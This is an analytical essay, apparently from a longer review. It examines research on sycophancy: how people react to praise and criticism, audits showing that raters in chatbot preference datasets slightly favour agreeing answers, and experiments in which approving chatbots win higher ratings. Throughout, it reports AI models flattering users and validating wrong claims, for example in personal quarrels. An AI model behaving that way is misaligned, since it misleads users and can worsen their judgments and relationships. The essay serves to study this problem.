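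In *Reactions to a Black Professional: Motivated Inhibition and Activation of Conflicting Stereotypes*, Sinclair and Kunda (1999) had a Black doctor, who fits two stereotypes with opposite implications for competence, praise or criticize participants. After criticism, stereotypes about Black people came to participants' minds more readily and stereotypes about doctors less readily. After praise, the reverse happened. They also report that highly prejudiced people were especially likely to suppress the racial stereotype when it conflicted with the impression they wanted to form, since they had more to suppress in order to accept a Black doctor's praise.

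Students seem to judge their teachers in a similar way. Macmillan's *Self-esteem Threat and Gender Bias*, a figure based on Sinclair and Kunda's data, compares students' evaluations of male and female instructors. Students who had done well rated the two about equally, but students who had lower grades rated the women as less competent than the men. Students do not receive grades at random, so this comparison is less conclusive than the experiment with managers.

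People also hold conflicting stereotypes about AI. They may think of a chatbot as a tireless calculator that has read every business book, or as a machine that makes things up. Users could recall the first stereotype when a chatbot praises them and the second when it criticizes them. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, but researchers could use the same design by having one praise or criticize users and then asking them how reliable they think AI systems are in general.

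### Avoiding the critic

Someone who dislikes a critic can often find a kinder one. *Shopping for Confirmation* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2016) studied about 250 employees of a food processing company in the western United States. The employees rated themselves and each other every December, and named the colleagues in their network every January. Between 2012 and 2015, those who got disconfirming feedback from a colleague were more likely to drop the relationship the next year. If their job required them to keep working with that person, they sought out new colleagues who had few ties to their usual circle. Employees who responded in these ways performed worse over the following year.

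Colleagues who already got on badly might give each other harsher reviews and also drift apart, so the researchers ran an experiment. They had 305 students write a short story and rate its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that rated the story two points above or below the student's own rating. Of the students who got the higher rating, 70.1% wanted their partner's advice in a later trivia task, compared with 56.2% of those who got the lower one. If the groups were about equal in size, this gap has a p-value of roughly 0.01.

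Green and colleagues call the higher rating "confirming", but it missed the students' own rating by as much as the lower one did. Students who only wanted a partner to see them as they saw themselves should have been equally put off by both, so the difference in their reactions looks more like self-enhancement than self-verification. However, a student's opinion of a story they have just written is not very settled. In a second experiment, the researchers got the same results when the confirming partner gave exactly the student's own rating.

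The lower rating also made students feel more threatened, and students who felt more threatened were less interested in their partner's advice. Once the researchers accounted for threat, the feedback had no further detectable effect. But with a standard error of 0.21, the remaining effect could be as large as the effect through threat, which was about 0.22 (0.60 × 0.36).

Another reason for caution is that other researchers have raised concerns about data in several of Gino's papers. Some of her co-authors then set up a website, Many Co-Authors, which records whether she was involved in collecting the data for each study. It has an entry for a different paper about negative news that she wrote with Staats. This is not evidence of a problem with the food company or short story studies, but a replication by other researchers would make their findings more trustworthy.

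A chatbot user can leave a critic more easily than an employee can, by switching to a different chatbot. If users who dislike criticism leave, the developer of a frank chatbot will collect ratings mainly from people who tolerate criticism.

### People who ask for criticism

The evidence so far suggests that people usually protect themselves from bad news, but they sometimes ask for it. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, argue that people want more criticism as they become more expert. They compared beginning and advanced students of French, then students who did and didn't belong to environmental groups. Finally, they made women feel like experts or novices in nail care by changing the answer options on a questionnaire. A woman who had a manicure every few months would be at the bottom of a scale that ran up to "once a week", but at the top of one that ran up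 to "more than once every 2 years".

| What people wanted | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest in a French teacher who stresses strengths (1–7) | 4.96 | 4.25 |
| Interest in a French teacher who stresses mistakes (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.45 |
| Asked about their ineffective environmental habits, not their effective ones | 74% | 92% |
| Asked how to improve their nail care, not what they did well | 74% | 100% |

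Even most novices asked for criticism when they had to choose. Finkelstein and Fishbach suggest that novices are still deciding whether to commit to a goal, so they want praise as encouragement, whereas experts have already committed and want to know how much further they have to go. The nail-care result supports the idea that feeling like an expert is enough to make people more interested in criticism, because the two groups had about the same actual experience.

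These people chose what to hear before hearing it, and the Israeli students who paid to retake questionnaires that had contradicted them were in a similar position. A chatbot rater has already read the criticism. This difference matters because people who ask for criticism may still react badly to it. Two weeks after students in Finkelstein and Fishbach's environmental study chose between praise and criticism, the researchers randomly gave them one or the other and asked how much of a possible $25 prize they would donate to Greenpeace. Members of environmental groups offered an average of $8.53 after criticism and $2.92 after praise. Novices offered $1.24 after criticism and $8.31 after praise, although three-quarters of them had asked for criticism.

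Donations don't directly measure how people judge feedback, and Finkelstein and Fishbach asked for such judgments only in a follow-up with 53 women. On a seven-point scale, the women rated the reliability of praise for their nail care at 5.46 and that of criticism at 4.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported standard deviations are larger than a seven-point scale allows, so this result deserves little weight.

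The criticism was also mild. The women learned that they should drink more water and moisturise more often, advice few people would take personally, but the confident students in the speech experiment read that they seemed socially unsure of themselves. This may explain why confidence was associated with rejecting criticism in the speech experiment and seeking it in the other study. An experienced caterer should be glad to hear that their packaging costs too much, but might be less glad to hear that they have misjudged their customers for ten years. Grimes (2018) notes in *The Pivot* that founders may see parts of their ideas as tied to who they are and resist revising them. So expertise should make raters more receptive to corrections of their methods, but might make them less receptive to corrections that threaten their identity.

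### Making criticism easier to accept

If threat starts the process, reducing the threat should make people judge criticism more fairly. One way to reduce it is self-affirmation, in which people think about something they value in themselves before they face the bad news. Green and colleagues report that when people had a chance to do this, they no longer found the disconfirming feedback threatening and kept the relationship with the person who gave it, even though the criticism was just as harsh. This strengthens the case that threat drives people away, because the researchers changed the threat instead of only measuring it.

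Self-affirmation would be awkward to build into a chatbot, since users want an answer and not a writing exercise. Adding some encouragement to the answer is easier. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, tested this with 137 people who wrote a cover letter for a job in social media. Between three and seven days later, each of them received a harsh critique that GPT-4 had written about their letter, with a score of 4 out of 5 or 2 out of 5 that the researchers had assigned at random. For about half of them, a positive summary of roughly 50 words followed the critique, which itself stayed unchanged. The participants revised their letters and then rated the feedback. These were the average results, with the two score groups combined:

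| Measure (1–7) | Critique alone | Critique and positive summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How positive the feedback felt | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Fairness of the feedback | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Fairness of the reviewer | 5.15 | 5.80 |
| Own effort and quality of the revision | 5.15 | 5.62 |

The summary did not reliably change how useful people found the feedback or how expert they thought the reviewer was. People who received it thought they had revised their letters better, but two raters who did not know the purpose of the study gave all four groups similar scores, averaging between 12.9 and 13.5 on a scale from 4 to 20.

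The "fairness" scale asked whether the feedback was fair, but also whether it was constructive and relevant and gave helpful suggestions. The "usefulness" scale asked whether people had applied the feedback. So a few encouraging sentences made the feedback seem more helpful, without any sign that it helped more. Raters' judgments of which chatbot answer is more helpful are probably closer to the "fairness" scale than to the "usefulness" scale.

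Some participants rejected the criticism in the way Kunda describes. One who received only the critique was annoyed because the reviewer "does not understand my point of view". Another ignored the rudest parts and insisted that the letter was not too casual. That person may have been right, since GPT-4 had instructions to be harsh and some of its complaints were probably unfair.

Encouragement can also turn into flattery. In one example, the critique described an applicant's letter as rambling, far too informal and based on a misunderstanding of the job's basics, but the summary called it "a promising foundation". A chatbot could avoid this by praising only what deserves it, such as by telling the lunch-plan user that the market research is thorough but that every meal will lose $2. Yang and colleagues made sure that the criticism stayed in the feedback. A chatbot that learns from ratings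 has no such rule, and might learn that it can please users just as well by keeping the encouragement and leaving out the criticism.

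## What existing preference datasets reward

Whether a chatbot learns to leave out criticism depends on which answers its raters choose. Several groups have published their raters' choices, so other researchers can check how often the more agreeable answer won. These researchers have found that raters slightly prefer agreement, by an amount that varies between datasets. Some of this preference is justified, because users are often right.

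### Matching the user's views

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum of the features:

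P(rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight α measures how much the feature helps an answer win when everything else is equal. The regression was Bayesian, so it combined the data with a starting assumption that every weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

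The fitted model predicted 71.3% of the held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's chances of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56% (an α of about 0.24). The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the model's starting assumption pulls all the weights toward zero.

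Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Because the regression included both features, it estimates how much matching the user's views helps when GPT-4 rated the two answers equally truthful. This is some evidence that raters did not choose answers that matched the user's views only because those answers were correct. But GPT-4 must have missed some errors, and in those cases the regression could attribute a rater's choice to agreement when the rater chose the answer for its accuracy.

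Many requests have no correct answer to compare with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies personal advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to hang bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o commends the user's intention to clean up. This is closer to flattery than agreeing with the user about a date or a capital city.

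The ELEPHANT test uses an AI model to check answers for several kinds of face-saving. It was first applied to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept a questionable premise. One dataset, UltraFeedback, records the preferences of an AI judge, so it is only indirect evidence about people. A later version of the work covered four datasets and found significantly more social sycophancy in preferred answers, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the differences were small.

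Emotional validation isn't always sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer test, objects that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the rest of the answer is correct and independent. "I can see how much work went into this, but you will lose $2 on every meal" would count as validation. So the first ELEPHANT result may show mainly that raters like a considerate tone.

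A clear bias in raters' choices would not prove that models learn sycophancy from those choices. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of openly documented models after each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Much of a chatbot's sycophancy may therefore come from the text and example answers it learned to imitate. The question for preference data is whether raters correct this tendency, leave it alone or make it worse.

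### An audit that checks whether the user was right

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published an audit designed to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. Their grader, an AI model, first lists the claims in a user's message and labels each one by how well the evidence supports it. It labels "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" contested. "My boss yelled at me today" is labeled unverifiable because nobody outside the conversation can check it. The remaining labels are valid, partially valid, and religious or value-based.

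The grader then scores how the answer treats the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions of a relevant concern and implicit validation fall in between. An answer that calls the lunch plan a sure success would score 6, and one that points out the loss on every meal would score 0 or 1. The grader also flags inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback, where it challenges a claim that is fine.

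To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, discussing the cases they disagreed on before settling their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 of them, or 92%. In the other 24, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers did not, so it somewhat overcounts sycophantic answers. It also matched the agreed label on 92 of 99 further examples labelled by five experienced annotators.

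These tests covered the yes-or-no flag, but the audit's main result depends on which of two answers is more agreeable, and this is harder to judge. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models grade the same pairs, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (first answer more agreeable, second more agreeable, or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. If the graders' mistakes are unrelated to which answer the rater chose, they make the measured preference for agreement smaller than the real one.

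### How often the more agreeable answer won

The audit sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. In the table, the margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from the audit's figures, excludes ties.

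| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters in both datasets chose it 59% of the time. This is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features, although they held other features constant and the audit did not. The preference almost disappears in Community Alignment. All three graders found a positive margin in every dataset, from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

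These margins count differences of any size equally, so a neutral answer beating a clarifying question counts as much as lavish praise beating a blunt correction. The most important comparisons for measuring flattery are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. The preference in those pairs could be stronger or weaker than the overall margin.

Raters chose answers that wrongly agreed with them more often than answers that wrongly contradicted them. Raters who cared only about accuracy would reject both. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers contained inappropriate agreement, that answer won 55% of the time. When only one contained inappropriate pushback, it won 26% of the time. The figures are 58% and 41% for HH-RLHF, and 50% and 39% for Community Alignment.

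Raters in all three datasets disliked being contradicted when they were right, as they should. None of the groups showed a matching dislike of agreement when the user was wrong, and in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, raters slightly favored the answer that wrongly agreed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since those results come from about 2,500 pairs in Chatbot Arena and 2,700 in HH-RLHF. The grader tends to label too many answers sycophantic, which could explain part of the advantage, since some of the agreement it marked as wrong was probably fine.

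### Which claims raters wanted confirmed

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also divided the comparisons by the validity of the user's claim and by its subject. These are some of the margins, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
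| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about oneself | too few | too few | −7.7 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Agreement had a clear advantage in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user's claim was valid, as one would hope. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. They add that even preferring agreement with valid claims could do harm, because a model trained on those preferences might learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

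The largest margin in the table is for people in Chatbot Arena who were wrong about morals or relationships. In the audit's example of this kind of request, which is not from Chatbot Arena, a parent whose landlord ignored mould for six months plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several accounts. The sycophantic answer sympathises and says other tenants should know, without mentioning that the reviews would be fake. People in a quarrel probably want someone on their side more than people who have misremembered a date do.

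Small samples make some of these figures unreliable. The table includes any cell with more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The +23.4 would still be above zero, but the −2.3 could easily be zero, and the −7.7 might be too. The audit also classifies a message by its least valid claim, and the average message in Chatbot Arena contains 2.5 claims, so some people in the "invalid, about morals" group may have been right about the moral question and wrong about something else.

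### Who wrote the prompts, and what the raters were asked

The datasets differ in who the raters were and what they were doing, which may explain some of the differences in their choices.

The HH-RLHF workers wrote the requests themselves, so their ratings are author-coupled, like those in Chatbot Arena. The audit mistakenly describes them as imagining that they had written the requests. They were asked to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer, and the detailed instructions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* told them to consider whether an answer was an honest attempt to "directly help me".

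The audit's description is still partly right about the workers' frame of mind, since many were probably inventing things to ask. Bai and colleagues sent their regular workers a list of ideas, including asking the model why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. They wanted the model to contradict this. That suggestion was for testing harmlessness, but anyone who makes up a false claim for a helpfulness task also knows it is false and loses nothing when the model says so. This may be why agreeing with users who were wrong about morals gained only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, compared with 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

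The researchers also gave workers instructions that could conflict. They told workers to check facts and be careful not to reward falsehoods, but also said that helping someone with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, so they cannot have checked very thoroughly. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the HH-RLHF margin may partly reflect the tastes of a few individuals. The researchers' own choices agreed with the workers' only about 63% of the time.

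Chatbot Arena has no paid workers. Anyone can write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote that A is better, B is better, they are tied or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The buttons don't define "better", so a visitor can vote for the answer that cheered them up. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This agreement is reassuring about the votes overall, but it would not reveal a bias confined to the minority of prompts in which people ask about themselves. Only 9.8% of the Chatbot Arena examples in the audit contained a claim about the user's view of themselves.

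Community Alignment combines prompts supplied by the researchers with the annotators' own. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour and chose their favourite of four answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that annotators went through training and attention checks, and explained their choice in writing in 44% of comparisons. All this may have made them more careful than someone trying out a free website.

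The datasets also differ in how their answers were produced. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so a stronger model that is also more agreeable can win because its answers are better overall. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write several answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. A secular and a religious answer to someone in mourning may be equally agreeable, which would help explain why 70% of the comparisons were ties. But ties don't explain why the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the remaining comparisons. Language doesn't explain it either, because the margin was just 0.7 points in the English part of the data.

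Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that varied answers and a representative group of annotators may protect against sycophancy. Three of these researchers also helped create Community Alignment. The three datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature made the difference.

### Four reasons to prefer agreement

A rater who chooses the more agreeable answer might do so because the user was right, because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief, because support seems kinder, or because the answer flatters the rater personally. These explanations make different predictions about which answer raters will favour:

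| Reason for preferring agreement | User is right | User is wrong, and is also the rater | User is wrong, and the rater is someone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user was right | Agreement | Correction | Correction |
| The rater shares the belief | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement, but only from raters who share it |
| Support seems kinder | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| The rater feels flattered | Agreement | Agreement | No effect |

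The datasets are best at testing whether agreeing answers won because the user was right. That explains much of the preference for agreement, but it can't explain why answers that wrongly agreed with the user won slightly more than half the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This conclusion depends on validity labels from an AI grader, which may have marked some users wrong because it lacked their knowledge of the subject.

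Kindness is harder to rule out as a reason raters prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the user's views separately from that of empathy, and the audit's grader counts supportive language as inappropriate agreement only if the answer also endorses a bad claim. Both results suggest that agreement is attractive even without a warm tone. However, raters may think that agreeing with someone is kind, and neither method can separate that from flattery.

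Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own messages, so it is almost impossible to tell whether they prefer a reply because they share the belief it expresses or because it flatters them. Community Alignment looks more promising because an annotator can share the belief behind a supplied prompt without having a personal stake in it. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. The audit doesn't report separate margins for supplied prompts and annotators' own. Even if it did, a larger margin for annotators' own prompts could reflect either shared belief or flattery, because people nearly always believe what they write. To separate the two, researchers would also need to know which of the other annotators shared the belief.

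The audit doesn't show the preference for agreement being strongest when users talk about themselves, although one might expect that if flattery were the main reason for it. In Chatbot Arena, valid claims about the user's own actions or work had a smaller margin than valid claims about facts. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, contested claims about oneself had a margin of −14.2 points, so the annotators preferred the less agreeable answers. That figure comes from 267 comparisons, which represent only about 89 separate choices.

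However, agreeing with people about themselves isn't always flattering. The audit's category includes self-views that are too harsh as well as ones that are too generous. If a user writes "I'm hopeless with money" and the answer says that they are being unfair to themselves, the grader records a challenge even though the user hears a compliment. A rater who loves flattery would choose that answer and lower the margin. Because the figures for claims about oneself combine cases where agreement flatters with cases where disagreement does, a low or negative margin does not show that raters resisted flattery. Testing that would require separating boasts from self-criticism.

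The best hint of a personal motive comes from how open users seemed to disagreement. The grader rated openness as low if the user was defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled. In Chatbot Arena, these users preferred agreement with unverifiable claims by 17.2 points, compared with 5.3 points among users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism were wrong, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. HH-RLHF shows a similar pattern for valid claims but the reverse for unverifiable ones. The stakes of the conversation had no consistent effect across the datasets.

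This is roughly what one would expect if people reward the answer that protects their pride, or if people who sound certain are more certain and therefore find the correction less believable. Community Alignment's written explanations may not show which is true, because someone who rejects unwelcome feedback can sincerely write that the other answer was more accurate. To separate the two, researchers would have to record raters' beliefs before showing them the answers, and then vary whether the praise is for the rater or for someone else.

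## Experiments in which people rate an AI that takes their side

An audit can only use the answers raters happened to see. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who gets an AI that takes their side, so a difference in ratings is unlikely to come from differences in the people or their questions.

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested how 41 people responded to praise from a computer. According to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how computer messages affect mood, each person thought of an animal and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The computer gave some people sincere praise, others praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and others generic remarks.

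People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, said they had performed better, and thought more highly of the computer than those who got generic remarks. Their reactions resembled those of people who got sincere praise, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a full standard deviation. The results still suggest that warning raters that a chatbot flatters everyone would not stop them from enjoying the flattery.

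### Taking sides in a quarrel

People now ask chatbots for advice on matters where they have more at stake than in a guessing game. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments about interpersonal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

Two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, used four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The disputes were about relatives, living arrangements, childcare and social expectations. Reddit's readers had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read one post, imagined that they had written it, and then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or blamed them.

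A warm reply might please people even if it blames them, so the researchers varied tone separately from verdict in the experiment with 804 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier preprint with the same title. They used GPT-4o's replies as the approving versions, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict, using the Reddit readers' arguments but keeping the original style. They then had it rewrite both versions in the voice of a close friend. In the experiment with 801 people, they used only the neutral tone, but told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

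In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

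| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
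| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after the AI disapproved, compared with 50% after it approved.

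People preferred the adviser that made them less willing to make peace, but the preference was modest. Approval raised quality ratings by 8% to 15% of the width of the scale, whereas praise raised confident students' liking for their evaluator by 37% in the 1987 speech experiment. Approval had a much larger effect on whether people thought they were in the right. There was no neutral group, so it is impossible to tell how much of this effect came from approval reassuring people and how much came from criticism persuading them.

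### From ratings to votes

Each of these people rated one adviser, but preference data record choices between answers. One can make a rough conversion. In the live chats, the confidence interval around the 0.46-point difference implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.41 points. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, and one picks a random person from each group, then

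P(the approving AI gets the higher rating) = Φ(0.46 / (1.41 × √2)) ≈ 0.59

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This happens to equal the 59% of untied comparisons that the more agreeable answer won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It would probably be higher if the same person rated both AIs, because some of the variation comes from people being generous or strict with everything they rate. But the contrast between the AIs was also much starker than in most preference data, where two answers rarely consist of complete approval and complete condemnation.

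The approving replies may have been rated higher partly because they were better. For the Reddit posts, the approving replies were GPT-4o's originals and the critical ones were rewrites, which could have made them less convincing. In the live chats, the critical AI had to condemn whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so many of these users may have behaved reasonably and had good reason to give a low rating to an AI that called their behavior morally unacceptable.

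The Reddit experiments are therefore better evidence that approval and accuracy can differ. An outside verdict had gone against the poster, but people imagining themselves as the poster still gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the verdict. The verdict is only a rough standard of accuracy, since it represents the views of one online community.

The effect was somewhat weaker for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, though it should be stronger if people reward approval because it protects their pride. The groups also differed in other ways. One read a single reply, while the other had a conversation in which they could argue back. People also remember their own conflicts in more detail and may have firmer opinions about them. But the result suggests that annotators who only imagine having written a prompt can still have this bias. It may also mean that much of the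 preference comes from something other than pride, such as sympathy with the person telling the story.

### Warmth, authorship and the right standard

A friendlier tone did not reliably change people's quality ratings or their view of who was right, so warmth alone can't explain why the approving AI did better. Tone did matter for moral trust. Approval raised it by 0.61 points, apparently when the tone was neutral, but a warm tone reduced this effect by 0.57 points, so people trusted the morals of a warm AI about equally whether it approved of them or blamed them. The preprint reported a similar pattern for willingness to return, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

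People rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought a person rather than an AI had written them. They trusted the AI less, but its approval influenced their judgment of the conflict as much as a person's did. This fits Fogg and Nass's conclusion that flattery works similarly whether it comes from a computer or a person.

The AI's approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the AI objective. Participants also had trouble recognising partiality. In the preprint, they described the approving AI with words like "fair" and "honest" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Even raters who value fairness can't penalise an answer for being one-sided if they don't notice that it is.

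*Science* published the experiments and later a letter about them, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but raises questions about method and interpretation. Meng's main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that popular online comments and expert advice may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

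*Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* replies that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the AI to play. Cheng and colleagues chose people with no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as a neutral source of information, and they got similar results when they used crowdworkers instead of Reddit readers. They don't know whether friends would be more or less supportive than strangers.

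Meng's objection mainly concerns a separate part of the work, where 11 AI models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 cases in which Reddit's readers had not. It weakens the rating experiments less, because they compare two groups of participants with each other, not with human advisers. Even if friends flatter just as much, people still gave better ratings to the AI that approved of them. But if a friend would have been right to offer support, some of what the researchers call sycophancy was warranted.

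### Choosing between three chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to a rater's task by having 500 people compare three chatbots. Each person described a personal situation they wanted advice about and took three turns with each chatbot, in random order and without descriptive labels. One chatbot agreed with the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three used the same model and the same instructions about tone. Because that model tends to validate people without being told to, the researchers had it remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers.

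When the researchers asked which chatbot people would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This result is more informative than the quarrel experiments because people could also choose a neutral chatbot that neither praised nor attacked them.

The other 227 people must have split 125 to 102 between the other two chatbots, because no other split gives the researchers' test statistic (χ² = 103.35), though it doesn't show which chatbot got more votes. These counts can be used to estimate how the sycophantic chatbot would have done in a two-way comparison, the usual format for preference data. The 273 people who chose it preferred it to both alternatives, so it would have beaten either one at least about 55% of the time. If everyone whose favourite was unavailable had switched to it, it would have won 75% or about 80% of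 the time, depending on which alternative it faced.

However, these people were choosing which chatbot to talk to for the rest of a conversation. Someone might choose the supportive one but admit that the critical one gave a better answer.

When people gave reasons for their choice, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

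In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the proportion of people who said that their favourite chatbot gave the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. Usefulness therefore doesn't explain why the sycophantic chatbot was more popular. But the study's conclusion that people did not choose it for the quality of its advice is slightly too strong, because those who preferred it were about as likely as anyone else to think that their favourite's advice was the most useful.

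Another of their experiments asked about usefulness more directly. After 391 people had discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, they rated four kinds of support. These were the sycophantic chatbot's advantages, in standard deviations:

| Kind of support | Advantage over the neutral chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
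| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People noticed the validation but did not conclude that the advice was more informative. The good feeling may influence how people answer a general question about quality, as it seems to have done in the quarrel experiments, but it is less likely to influence how they answer a question about information. A separate group of 228 people had said that they valued esteem support much less from an AI than from someone close to them, so what people say they want from a chatbot is a poor predictor of which one they will choose.

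### Enhancement, verification or an easy conversation

A user who says a chatbot "understood me best" could be responding to self-verification or to flattery. If they already think they handled a situation well, they may feel understood because the chatbot's agreement confirms that view or because it flatters them.

The large difference in esteem support is a better sign of self-enhancement, since that scale measures recognition of one's strengths. It doesn't prove that recognition determined which chatbot people chose, because the support ratings and the choices came from different people in separate experiments.

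Ease is a good explanation for why people avoided the challenging chatbot, which made them defend their views, but it explains less about why they avoided the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues report a clear difference in "easiest to talk to" only between people who chose the sycophantic chatbot and those who chose the challenging one. For "understood me best", people who chose the sycophantic chatbot also differed from those who chose the neutral one. Ease could also matter simply because someone who has already explained their problem three times may not want to answer more questions.

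### More agreement than usual earns nothing extra

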